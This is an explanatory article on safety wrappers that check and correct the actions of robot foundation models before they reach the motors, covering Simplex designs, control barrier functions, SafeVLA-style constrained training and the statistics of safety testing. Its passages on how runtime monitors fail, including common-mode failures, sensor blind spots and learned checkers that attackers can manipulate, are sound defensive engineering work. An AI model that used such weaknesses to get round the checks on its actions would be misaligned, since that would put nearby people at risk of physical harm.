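# Safety wrappers around foundation models and vision-language-action models that control machines

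## What is a safety wrapper, and what does it wrap?

A safety wrapper is a separate component between a learned controller and the motors of a robot or vehicle. It checks each action the controller proposes and can change or block it before the machine moves. The controller is increasingly a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. These models often perform well, but they come with no proof that they will avoid harm.

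The literature has no settled name for the component, and uses "safety filter", "shield", "guardrail" and "runtime monitor" for roughly the same thing. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, lists "shielding" as the representative defence at the stage where a decision becomes motion. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "guardrail" instead. Its definition requires every plan or command to go through the guardrail before reaching the hardware, which excludes a monitor that only logs warnings.

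### The model inside

The controller inside the wrapper is often a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Google coined the term in July 2023 for its RT-2 model (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Some writers expand VLA as "video-language-action", but they mean the same family of models.

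To build RT-2, Google's researchers took a language model that also accepted images and trained it further on more than 130,000 demonstrations in which people steered robots by remote control. At each step, the model received a new camera image and a prompt for the robot's next action in a task, such as moving a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. It returned a short string of numbers that encoded a target position for the gripper, a rotation and how far to open the fingers. The arm moved a few inches, and the model then received the same prompt with a new image. This cycle sometimes repeated dozens of times for one task.

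OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, is an example of a language model that outputs motion. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), it has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. It takes one image and an instruction and produces seven numbers, which *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes as a change in the pose of the robot's hand. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains how these numbers are encoded as tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For each number, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. They reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary to stand for those bins, so the model predicts the next movement the same way it predicts the next word.

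As a side effect, this encoding prevents any single command from being much larger than the commands in the training data. This does little for safety, because an ordinary-sized step toward a glass can still knock it over.

Later models produce a whole run of actions at once, which roboticists call an action chunk. π0.5 ("pi oh five"), from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a well-documented example. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested it on wheeled robots with two arms and four cameras. The model takes in the images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put away the dishes". It works in two stages:

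1. It writes a subtask in plain words, such as "pick up the plate".
2. Given the subtask, the images and the joint positions, it generates a chunk of 50 actions. Each action is a list of 18 or 19 numbers that sets targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels.

The robot executes 50 of these actions per second, so one chunk covers about a second of movement. Because the model generates each chunk by refining random noise in ten steps, the same scene can produce somewhat different movements on different runs.

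Like most VLA models, π0.5 learned chiefly by imitation. Its developers adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

Here $o_t$ is the sensor reading at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk. The formula contains no term for collisions. If the trained model steers around a glass, that is because the people in the demonstrations steered around obstacles.

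The step after the model produces its output matters most for wrappers. On these robots, the targets go to PD controllers, simple routines that drive each joint toward its target with a force that depends on the remaining error and how fast that error is changing. Black and colleagues state that this happens "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection", so the motors attempt whatever the model outputs. A safety wrapper goes between the model and these controllers.

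Developers have since released stronger models. In November, Google DeepMind introduced its newest, Gemini Robotics 2.5, as its most capable VLA model (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), from April, presents a model that also accepts pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the current step, and labels for the desired speed and quality. In October the company opened its latest models to outside developers through an online service. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows early deployments, including an autonomous wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah with no operator inside. Most of these deployments ran the model in the cloud, and some had network problems. When the model runs in the cloud, at least part of the wrapper has to run on board the machine, because the wrapper must handle a lost connection.

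### One action, from camera to motor

In this example, a model like π0.5 controls a robot arm on a kitchen counter. The arm's task is to put a bowl in the sink, and a drinking glass stands close to the path between the gripper and the bowl. The distances that follow are illustrative.

The model receives images from the cameras and the arm's position from the joint sensors. It writes the subtask "pick up the bowl" and generates 50 targets, 20 milliseconds apart. The first target is 1 cm from the gripper's current position, 0.8 cm forward, toward the bowl, and 0.6 cm sideways, toward the glass. This is the nominal action, the model's output before any correction. Without a wrapper, it would go directly to the PD controllers.

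With a wrapper, the command first goes to a second program, which also receives the arm's current position and an estimate of where the glass is, perhaps from a depth camera. Its designers have set two rules. The gripper must stay at least 3 cm from the glass, and in any one step it may cover no more than a fifth of the remaining distance to that 3 cm boundary.

When the gripper is 20 cm from the glass, 17 cm remain, and the rule allows up to 3.4 cm of sideways movement. The proposed movement is only 0.6 cm, so the wrapper passes the action unchanged.

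Once the gripper is 4 cm from the glass, only 1 cm remains and the allowance has shrunk to 0.2 cm. The wrapper now alters the action. It cuts the sideways part from 0.6 cm to 0.2 cm and leaves the forward part alone, so the arm still makes progress toward the bowl. (Control barrier functions, the standard mathematical tool for formal filters, impose limits of this general shape.)

Then the arm blocks the depth camera's view of the glass. Without a reliable position for the glass, the wrapper can't compute an allowance, so it discards the nominal action and hands over to a fallback controller, here a routine that brakes the joints and holds them still. Wang and colleagues use a similar hypothetical case to show what can go wrong without such a fallback. A robot's internal record loses a hidden obstacle, the planner picks a path that looks clear, and by the time the error becomes apparent,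 the robot has too little time to stop.

In all three cases the PD controllers turn the target they receive into motor commands, and the wrapper runs again 20 milliseconds later. Running this often is useful because, if the robot plays out a full chunk, the last action is based on images about a second old. At this speed, the gripper moves half a metre in that time. A wrapper that reads new sensor data at every step can respond to a glass that someone has just moved.

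Stopping is a good fallback for an arm with an empty gripper, but a worse one for a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. In this example from Kim and colleagues, a crude rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot mid-motion, still holding the pan. They would prefer the robot to keep a wider distance, slow down and set the pan somewhere farther away, and to stop only if it cannot keep that distance.

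The same paper also adds an earlier check. Its "action gate" handles individual motor commands, as described above, while its "decision gate" examines plans. When a plan looks dangerous, the decision gate blocks it and triggers replanning or a question to the user. In a model like π0.5, the written subtask would be a natural place for a decision gate, because the danger in "put the toy on the stove" is easier to recognise in words than in a list of joint positions.

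### Where the two-controller design comes from

The idea of pairing a capable controller with a trusted one is older than foundation models. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s under the name Simplex, for control software that operators needed to upgrade without shutting down the plant. Sha set out the general argument in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A Simplex system has a performance controller, which does the task well but is too complicated to verify, and a safety controller, which does the task less well but is simple enough to verify thoroughly. A small piece of decision logic monitors the machine and switches to the safety controller when the performance controller is about to put the machine in a state from which the safety controller could not recover.

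Sha's article cited the Boeing 777, whose flight computers ran a sophisticated new controller alongside a secondary one based on the well-tried control laws of the older 747.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the safety controller. In the kitchen example, the arm approaches the glass at 0.3 metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it travels 0.6 cm during the 20 milliseconds before the brake command takes effect and another 0.9 cm while braking. If the decision logic waits until less than 1.5 cm of clearance is left, the arm will hit the glass even if the safety controller works correctly. The logic therefore has to check whether the safety controller can still keep the machine safe, which is a stricter test than whether the machine is safe now.

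Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM published a practice for it in 2017, aimed at unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify by conventional means. The automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter works on the same principle. It continually computes whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the terrain, and if the margin is about to run out, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. The performance controller here is a human pilot. The system does not need a mathematical model of the pilot's reasoning, because it works from the aircraft's state and the ground below. Not needing such a model also makes the design attractive for neural networks with billions of parameters.

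In classic Simplex, either the performance controller or the safety controller runs the machine. Many newer wrappers add the middle option from the kitchen example, adjusting the nominal action as little as they can. This is usually better for the task, because an arm that brakes whenever it nears a glass may never reach the bowl.

### Formal filters, rule-based limits and learned checkers

Wrappers differ greatly in the kind of evidence that supports them. Kim and colleagues sort them by what they inspect, which puts industrial safety standards and control-theoretic filters in the same class because both constrain physical motion. Sorting them by evidence is more useful for judging what a wrapper can guarantee.

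A formal filter is a wrapper whose corrections are justified by a mathematical proof. Its designers define a safe set, the states they want the machine to stay in, such as every arm position at least 3 cm from the glass. They write equations for how the machine moves and prove that if it starts in the safe set and the filter corrects every action, it never leaves, a property called forward invariance. The proof holds however bad the nominal actions are, but only if the equations are accurate enough and the safe set describes the real danger. Kim and colleagues argue that both conditions often fail for robots in unstructured surroundings.

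Rule-based limits are fixed thresholds that engineers choose based on experience, testing or a standard. They typically cap the arm's speed, stop the motors when a force sensor reads too high, or keep the arm out of part of the workspace. They need little computation, are easy to inspect, and can run on very reliable hardware. A speed cap makes a collision gentler, which matters a lot when the arm hits a person, but it does not stop a slow arm from pushing a glass off the counter. The example's rule about a fifth of the remaining distance is a sensible rule of thumb on its own, and it becomes part of a formal filter if someone proves that the real arm can always obey it.

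Learned checkers are themselves trained models. One might predict what will happen if the robot carries out an action, while another might be a language model that reads the plan and judges whether it is acceptable. They can recognize a wider range of dangers than simpler filters can. Kim and colleagues give the example of handing someone a knife, where a filter that tracks only distances cannot represent the danger. But learned checkers can hallucinate, attackers can manipulate them, and they become less reliable in situations unlike their training data. They may also fail at the same moments as the model they check. Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures when the component that proposes an action and the one that evaluates it share data or internal representations. Using a checker from a different company only partly solves this, because models from different developers can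 also share training data.

Of these three, only formal filters come with a theorem that the machine will stay in its safe set. Some learned checkers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds how often a prediction will be wrong on cases resembling those used to calibrate it. That bound applies to the checker's error rate and doesn't restrict where the arm goes when the checker errs.

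Designers can combine the three in one machine, with a learned checker screening the plan, a formal filter correcting each movement and a hard speed cap beneath both. The theorem then covers only the formal filter. If the filter relies on a neural network to estimate where the glass is, the guarantee holds only while that estimate is accurate enough.

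## Why add a separate layer instead of training the model to be safe?

Engineers usually give four reasons for adding a wrapper: imitation learning doesn't guarantee safe behavior; catastrophes are rare in training data; a penalty applied during training is not a hard limit; and engineers can verify a small separate layer on its own, then keep it when they replace the model. The fourth reason is the strongest, mainly because it saves so much testing. The second is much weaker once training moves into simulation. Training the model never to propose a harmful action would avoid the delay, cost and extra point of failure that a wrapper adds, and the model already learns everything else from data.

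### Safe demonstrations don't guarantee a safe model

A model trained only on safe demonstrations may still act unsafely. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. First, more data brings the model closer to the demonstrators' behaviour, but no amount of it proves that the model will never do something dangerous. Second, a model with no explicit knowledge of a constraint has to infer it from examples, which may take an unreasonable number of them. Some of those examples, such as a person stepping into the path of a heavy industrial arm, would be too dangerous to record.

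In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on about 300 demonstrations in which people steered an arm to pick up fruit and balls without hitting anything. The model frequently drove the arm into the table, and when there were obstacles, it often knocked them over while completing the task. Distribution shift probably explains part of this. A small error puts the arm somewhere no demonstrator had put it, and with no close example to copy, the model is likely to make a larger error next.

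Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested safe demonstrations on a much larger scale. Their simulated benchmark has 75 tasks in five suites. Four cover physical safety: grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds an object in mid-air. The fifth tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. To produce demonstrations, a person marked a few key poses, and a motion planner given exact data about the scene computed collision-free paths between them. After people screened the results, 19,664 demonstrations of 40 tasks remained. The training data excluded the hardest level of each suite.

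They then fine-tuned eight VLA models on these demonstrations. Any safety violation ended the episode and counted as a failure, so the success rates include only episodes completed without a violation. π0.5 did best overall, with rates from 35% (grasping objects in unfamiliar orientations) to 89% (working with a person). The original OpenVLA never got above 22%.

Many of the failures were harmless. In the easiest clutter tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 58% of episodes and collided in only 2.7%. In other failed episodes, the models hesitated until time ran out or picked up the wrong object without a collision. π0.5 also showed some evidence of real spatial skill. When the researchers removed the obstacles, it moved straight to the target instead of repeating the detours from its training data. But when they rearranged the objects, its collision rate rose to 6.3%.

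Cui and colleagues conclude that more safe data helps. On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, going from 50 to 500 demonstrations per task cut π0.5's collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%. This evidence is weak because five tasks, ten trials each and three training seeds make about 150 episodes, so the difference is roughly 19 collisions against 15, which could easily be chance. Even if the drop is real and each further tenfold increase in data cut the rate by the same proportion, it would take nine or ten more such increases to get down to 1%. The motion planner had no collisions on the same tasks, but it was given exact object positions, while the model had to rely on its sensors.

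### Manufacturing the accidents

Serious accidents are rare in recordings of real robots, partly because operators work hard to prevent them. Kim and colleagues describe a mismatch between learning, which fits what is common in the data, and physical safety, which depends on rare worst cases.

In simulation, researchers can create as many accidents as they like. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this for a mobile robot that finds and picks up household objects. They drew on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and defined five kinds of hazard:

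- tight corners where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly
- obstacles that the robot has seen but that are now out of view
- fragile items close to the target
- precariously balanced objects, such as a knife on a table edge
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Each violation adds 1 to the episode's cost. The researchers then trained the model by constrained reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping its costs under set limits:

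$$\max_{\theta}\ J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\theta) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_{c_i}$ is the expected total cost of violations of type $i$, and $b_i$ is the limit for that type. To solve this, the training algorithm gives each type of violation a penalty weight $\lambda_i$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[-J_r(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_{c_i}(\theta) - b_i\big)\Big]$$

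The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls once the cost is below it. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a comparison method, settled at. FLaRe also fine-tunes a VLA model by reinforcement learning, but rewards only task performance.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per episode, FLaRe | Cost per episode, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
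| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and the model became slightly better at performing them. The manufactured hazards mattered, because when the same training was done in simple one-room scenes without them, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success fell to 64.5%.

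The rarity of accidents is a good argument against relying on recordings, but a much weaker one against training in simulation. In simulation, someone still has to think of each hazard before the model can practise avoiding it. A formal filter has the same problem, because someone has to define its safe set.

### A limit on the average

SafeVLA's fetching robot still averaged about eight violations per episode. The constraint allows this because it applies to expected cost, an average over episodes. For finding an object, FLaRe's cost settled at 11.6, so the limit was about 2.3. A robot meets that limit if it has two violations in every episode, or if it has none in 99 episodes and 200 in the hundredth.

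*VLSA* (2025), which introduces AEGIS, a filter for VLA models, criticizes SafeVLA on the grounds that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective and nothing enforces the boundary when the robot is running. The criticism is fair about run time but a little too harsh on the training method. Zhang and colleagues' adjustable weights gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same cost limit, and the trained model stayed under its limit for finding an object. Its worst episodes were also much milder than FLaRe's, with a maximum cost about one thirty-fifth as high.

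Averages can also make a model look safer than it is. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, retested SafeVLA and counted an episode as a success only if the robot reached its goal with no violations. SafeVLA's success rate on the fetching task was 34%.

Their own method replaces the average with a worst case. Leaving out a discount factor, it estimates

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

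where $\ell$ is the safety margin, negative during a violation, and the maximum is over all possible ways of acting from state $s$. If $V(s)$ is at least zero, some way of continuing avoids every violation. During training, a neural network estimates a version of this value for each proposed action. Where it judges the action safe, the model trains only on the task, and elsewhere it trains only on getting back to safety. Compared with SafeVLA, Tayal and Nambi report 57% less cost on average across five benchmarks, and a safe-success rate 13 percentage points higher.

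For a robot that can hurt someone, the paper's results don't support its claim that the trained model is safe enough to deploy without a runtime shield. The average safety cost per episode was still between 1.3 and 6.9, and on the fetching task the robot finished without a violation only 49% of the time. An exact value function would guarantee safety, but the network only approximates one, using safety scores that another AI model assigns to camera images.

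### How many clean hours are enough?

A trained model could still be safe enough without a proof if testing showed that it almost never causes harm, but showing this is difficult because it takes so much testing.

Suppose each hour of operation carries a probability $p$ of a harmful contact, independently of the other hours. The chance of $n$ clean hours in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance:

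$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a robot causes fewer than one harmful contact per 10,000 hours, testers need to run it for about 30,000 hours without any harmful contact. That takes nearly three and a half years with one robot running day and night, or 12.5 days with a hundred robots. If one harmful contact occurs during testing, they need about 47,000 hours in total.

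A large company could manage this, but rarer and more serious harms take much longer to test for. The same hundred robots would need 34 years to show fewer than one severe injury per 10 million hours. Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need evidence besides test driving.

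The 3/n bound also applies only to the version of the system that operated for those hours. Retraining can change any of a model's billions of parameters, and nobody can yet tell from those changes which behaviours stayed the same. The earlier hours still give some reason for optimism about the retrained model, especially after a small update, but the bound no longer follows from them.

An air-hockey experiment shows that this is a practical worry. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Octo, an openly available robot model, on safe demonstrations and tested it at several points during training. The robot broke its safety limits, such as keeping its arm from hitting the table, and the violations grew with further training, so testing an early version would have underestimated the danger of a later one. In a later simulated version, Tölle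 and colleagues again found violations throughout training, though they don't report the same growth.

A developer that releases a new model every month would need about 41 robots running nonstop to collect 30,000 hours for each release, and about 41,000 robots for the 10-million-hour target.

### What a separate layer changes

Because a formal filter's proof doesn't depend on which actions the model proposes, it still holds, under the same assumptions, when the developer replaces the model. Tölle and colleagues put the same type of safety layer behind both π0 and Octo without training either model to work with it, and behind Octo it kept the robot within its limits at every stage of fine-tuning. Their layer needs a model of how the robot moves and constraints that someone has already written as equations. Engineers can examine those much more thoroughly than a neural network. (Certification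 is a related motive, since an assessor can examine a small fixed component more easily than a model that changes every few months.)

The layer still needs testing, because its sensors can fail and its equations can be wrong, but the tests can be much shorter. For example, if a model proposes a harmful movement once per 100 hours and the layer misses 1 in 100 of them, together they cause harm once per 10,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the layer misses fewer than 1 in 100, testers can provoke about 300 dangerous movements and check that it stops them all. Showing with the same confidence that the model proposes fewer than one harmful movement per 100 hours takes about 300 hours, if it proposes none in that time. These two results together give at least 90% confidence that the system causes harm less than once per 10,000 hours. Testing the model and layer together would take about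 30,000 hours without harm to show this with 95% confidence.

This reasoning depends on the layer's misses being independent of the model's mistakes. Suppose both rely on cameras that can't detect clear glass, and half of the model's harmful proposals involve clear glass. The layer then misses at least half of the harmful proposals, and harm occurs about once per 200 hours. The 300 provoked movements would not reveal this unless some involved clear glass. The provoked movements also have to resemble the ones a new model will make, though this resemblance matters less for a formal filter, as long as its sensors supply accurate positions.

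### The argument that modular guardrails are necessary

In a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim and colleagues go further and argue that robots running foundation models need a separate safety architecture. They divide robot safety into three kinds. Action safety means keeping movements within physical limits, for example on collisions, joint angles and contact forces. Decision safety means behaving sensibly in context, such as not pouring coffee too fast. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time.

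The core claim is that robots in open environments face rare hazards and people whose behaviour keeps changing, and that under those conditions no mechanism can ensure all three kinds of safety if it sits entirely inside the model or in only one layer outside it. The paper rejects four rival views:

| Where safety should come from | Examples | What the paper says is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Human feedback, written principles | Nothing stops a bad action when the model errs in a new situation |
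| A check on actions | Industrial standards, formal filters | Dangers that depend on meaning or intent; accurate models of messy surroundings |
| A check on decisions | Language-model judges, uncertainty estimates | Physical safety during the movement; resistance to hallucination and manipulation |
| Adapting to people | Models of intent, preferences and trust | Any hard enforcement when the robot misreads someone |

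Kim and colleagues instead propose a modular guardrail. It shares no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. It consists of specialised parts that engineers can test and replace one at a time.

The paper supports its argument with reasoning and hypothetical examples, and reports no experiment that compares the designs. It is right that training alone leaves no backup if the model fails, but how much a backup helps depends on how often the backup fails and whether it fails at the same times as the model. It is also too strong to call a guardrail "necessary" for every robot, since a light, slow one might be safe enough without it. The same argument counts against using a formal filter alone, because the paper also rejects relying on a filter that only limits movement.

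Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail does not make the foundation model safer, and they see it as a complement to retraining. They also acknowledge that checks based on language models may be too slow to keep up with the robot.

### What training can do that a filter can't

A filter that corrects one action at a time can stop a robot from hitting a chair, but it usually can't reroute the robot through a different door. Training can change the whole route. Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with a vision-based control barrier function on SafeVLA's navigation task. The barrier method had a slightly lower safety cost per episode (1.22 against 1.44), but the robot reached its goal without a violation in only 24% of episodes, against 68% with ShieldVLA.

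Training can also use information that the real robot's sensors don't provide. A simulator records where every object is, including those behind the robot, and which ones will fall if something nudges the table. SafeVLA's training used this information to penalize unsafe behavior, and the trained model then had to avoid the hazards using only its cameras and joint readings. A filter on the same robot would need to detect each hazard while running.

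Another benefit appears when the robot can't complete its task. Zhang and colleagues gave their robots unfamiliar goals and instructions, which almost always led to failure. FLaRe's robot kept bumping into things and averaged a safety cost of 72 per episode. SafeVLA's averaged 2.2 because it tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

This learned caution weakens in unfamiliar conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the fetching scenes, the cost per episode rose from 9.0 to 15.3. They also ran the trained model on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. However, they present this as a demonstration and give no collision rate.

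*SafeDojo* (2026) argues against filters on the grounds that control barrier functions need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are impractical in open-ended settings. Its method trains a VLA model inside a learned video simulator, with a small network that predicts whether each proposed movement will touch an obstacle. The researchers compared it with AEGIS, SafeVLA and four other methods, all starting from the same model. With obstacles close to the target, its safe-success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. With obstacles farther along the path, a condition it had not trained on, it was only competitive with the best reinforcement-learning method that didn't use a learned simulator. The test shows that training can beat a filter at getting tasks done safely, but it doesn't cover what happens when a robot meets a hazard it wasn't trained on and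 nothing checks its movements.

Safety training and filtering combine easily, because training changes which actions the model proposes and the filter changes what happens to those proposals. In SafeDojo's comparison, the model behind the AEGIS filter had already been trained on collision-free demonstrations, which is a mild form of this combination. In the illustration above, if safety training cut the model's harmful proposals to a sixth, roughly the reduction in SafeVLA's costs, the combined rate would fall from once per 10,000 hours to once per 60,000. The reduction would be smaller if training mostly removed mistakes that the filter already caught. The filter would also intervene less often, which should leave the robot freer to finish its task. Kim and colleagues suggest designing the two together, so that the model learns not to keep proposing actions that the guardrail will reject.

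Self-driving companies face the same choice. Waymo puts a separate check behind its driving model, while some competitors rely more heavily on a single network trained end to end.

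## How does a formal filter produce a guarantee?

A formal filter checks one action at a time, but its guarantee covers everything the machine does afterwards. For example, the kitchen robot's rule lets the gripper cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance to the boundary in each step. At least four fifths of the distance is left after one step, and at least $0.8^n$ of it after $n$ steps. This fraction never reaches zero, so the gripper never crosses the boundary, whatever movements the model requests. The proof is complete if the glass stays still and the arm moves exactly as commanded. Real arms take time to slow down, and much of the work in designing a formal filter goes into making a similar argument hold for them.

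### The barrier condition

Control engineers often state the argument in continuous time. They describe the machine by its state $x$, a list of numbers such as joint positions and speeds, and choose a function $h$ that measures how far the machine is from danger. The safe set consists of the states where $h$ is not negative:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

Suppose the gripper is 12 cm from the glass, and its designers want it to stay at least 2 cm away. They can define $h$ as the distance minus the margin, so $h = 0.12 - 0.02 = 0.10$ metres. (These numbers are again illustrative.)

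The crudest way to keep $h$ from becoming negative is to forbid any decrease at all. This is safe, but a gripper that can never move closer to the glass can't reach much of the counter. Several earlier methods amounted to this restriction, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain in their tutorial. The modern condition lets $h$ fall quickly while the machine is far from the boundary, and more slowly as it gets close:

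$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the machine takes action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function of $h$ that is zero when $h$ is zero. The simplest $\alpha$ is a constant times $h$, and engineers usually write $\alpha$ for the constant too. If every state has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality, $h$ is a control barrier function (CBF).

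Assume for now that the filter sets the gripper's speed directly. When the gripper moves toward the glass at speed $v$, $\dot{h} = -v$, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

$$v \le \alpha h$$

With $\alpha = 5$ per second, the speed limit at 10 cm from the boundary is $5 \times 0.10 = 0.5$ m/s. If the model commands 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s. At 1 cm, the limit is 0.05 m/s. If the gripper started at 10 cm and the model kept commanding 0.8 m/s, the gripper would still be 0.7 mm short of the boundary after one second.

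### Why the condition is enough

When $\alpha$ is a constant, the proof takes one line of calculus. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and look at how the product changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{\alpha t}\right) = (\dot{h} + \alpha h)\,e^{\alpha t} \ge 0$$

The product never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If $h$ starts at or above zero, it stays there, which makes the safe set forward invariant. The factor $e^{-\alpha t}$ corresponds to $0.8^n$ in the kitchen rule.

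For other choices of $\alpha$, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relies on a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The machine can leave the safe set only by passing through a state where $h = 0$ while $h$ is falling. By Nagumo's theorem, the set is forward invariant exactly when $h$ isn't falling at any point on the boundary. Since $\alpha(0) = 0$, the barrier condition requires $\dot{h} \ge 0$ on the boundary, so the safe set is forward invariant.

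The theorem requires the slope of $h$ to be nonzero on the boundary. If $h$ were the cube of the clearance, for example, $\dot{h}$ would be zero at the boundary at any speed, and a gripper crossing the boundary would pass the test. The filtered controller must also be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out sudden jumps in its output when the state changes slightly. Without this, the same starting state can have several mathematically possible futures, and some of them may leave the set.

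Outside the safe set, $h$ is negative, so the condition forces it to rise and the filter steers the machine back. This lets the method tolerate small errors. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a slightly larger set stays forward invariant despite disturbances. Suppose the gripper sometimes moves toward the glass up to 5 cm/s faster than the filter commands. The condition weakens to $\dot{h} \ge -5h - 0.05$, and $h$ can fall no lower than $-0.05/5$ metres, or $-1$ cm. The gripper may use up half of its 2 cm margin, but it won't touch the glass.

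### Choosing the closest permitted action

Usually many actions satisfy the condition. To interfere with the task as little as possible, the filter picks the one closest to the nominal action:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

For many robots, the equations of motion have the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which the action $u$ enters linearly. The condition is then also linear in $u$, and the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. The permitted actions lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the nominal action is on the other side, the filter moves it to the nearest point on that boundary.

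With a single obstacle and direct control of velocity, the solution fits in one formula. Let $n$ be a direction of length 1 pointing from the glass to the gripper:

$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \max\left(0,\ -\alpha h - n \cdot u_{\text{nom}}\right) n$$

Suppose the model requests 0.8 m/s toward the glass and 0.3 m/s across. The limit on speed toward the glass is 0.5 m/s, so the filter adds 0.3 m/s away from the glass. The gripper then approaches at 0.5 m/s and still moves across at 0.3 m/s.

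Each additional obstacle or joint limit adds another inequality to the program. In 2016, Ames and colleagues reported that controllers based on similar programs ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars. That is at least four times the rate at which π0.5's robots execute actions, which is 50 per second.

### The proof doesn't depend on the model

The main theorem in the 2019 tutorial by Ames and colleagues applies to any Lipschitz continuous controller that always chooses a permitted action. The nominal action appears only in the quantity that the program minimises, so it affects which permitted action the filter selects but not which actions are permitted. The guarantee therefore still holds when the model changes. AEGIS, the filter for VLA models, has a theorem of this type.

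A VLA model's output can jump from one update to the next, which sits awkwardly with the requirement of continuity. The discrete-time version of the condition avoids this problem. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it as

$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\alpha(h(x_k)), \quad \text{with } \alpha(r) \le r$$

where $k$ counts the steps. The kitchen rule is the case $\alpha(r) = r/5$, and its proof by counting steps needs no continuity at all. In exchange, it covers only the instants at which the filter checks the state. Designers have to show separately that the arm can't cross the boundary and return between two checks.

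The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish its task. If the glass is directly between the gripper and the bowl, the model may keep commanding forward motion while the filter keeps cancelling it, and the arm stops at the boundary. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that such stopping points can be stable, so a small nudge may not free the robot.

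### When the brakes are too weak

So far the gripper could change speed instantly. Now suppose its motors can slow it by at most 2 m/s².

The clearance is $h = d - 0.02$, where $d$ is the distance to the glass. When the gripper approaches at 0.5 m/s, the speed limit $5h$ falls by 2.5 m/s every second. To stay under it, the gripper has to brake at 2.5 m/s², which its motors can't do. No available action satisfies the condition, so $h$ is not a valid CBF for this arm.

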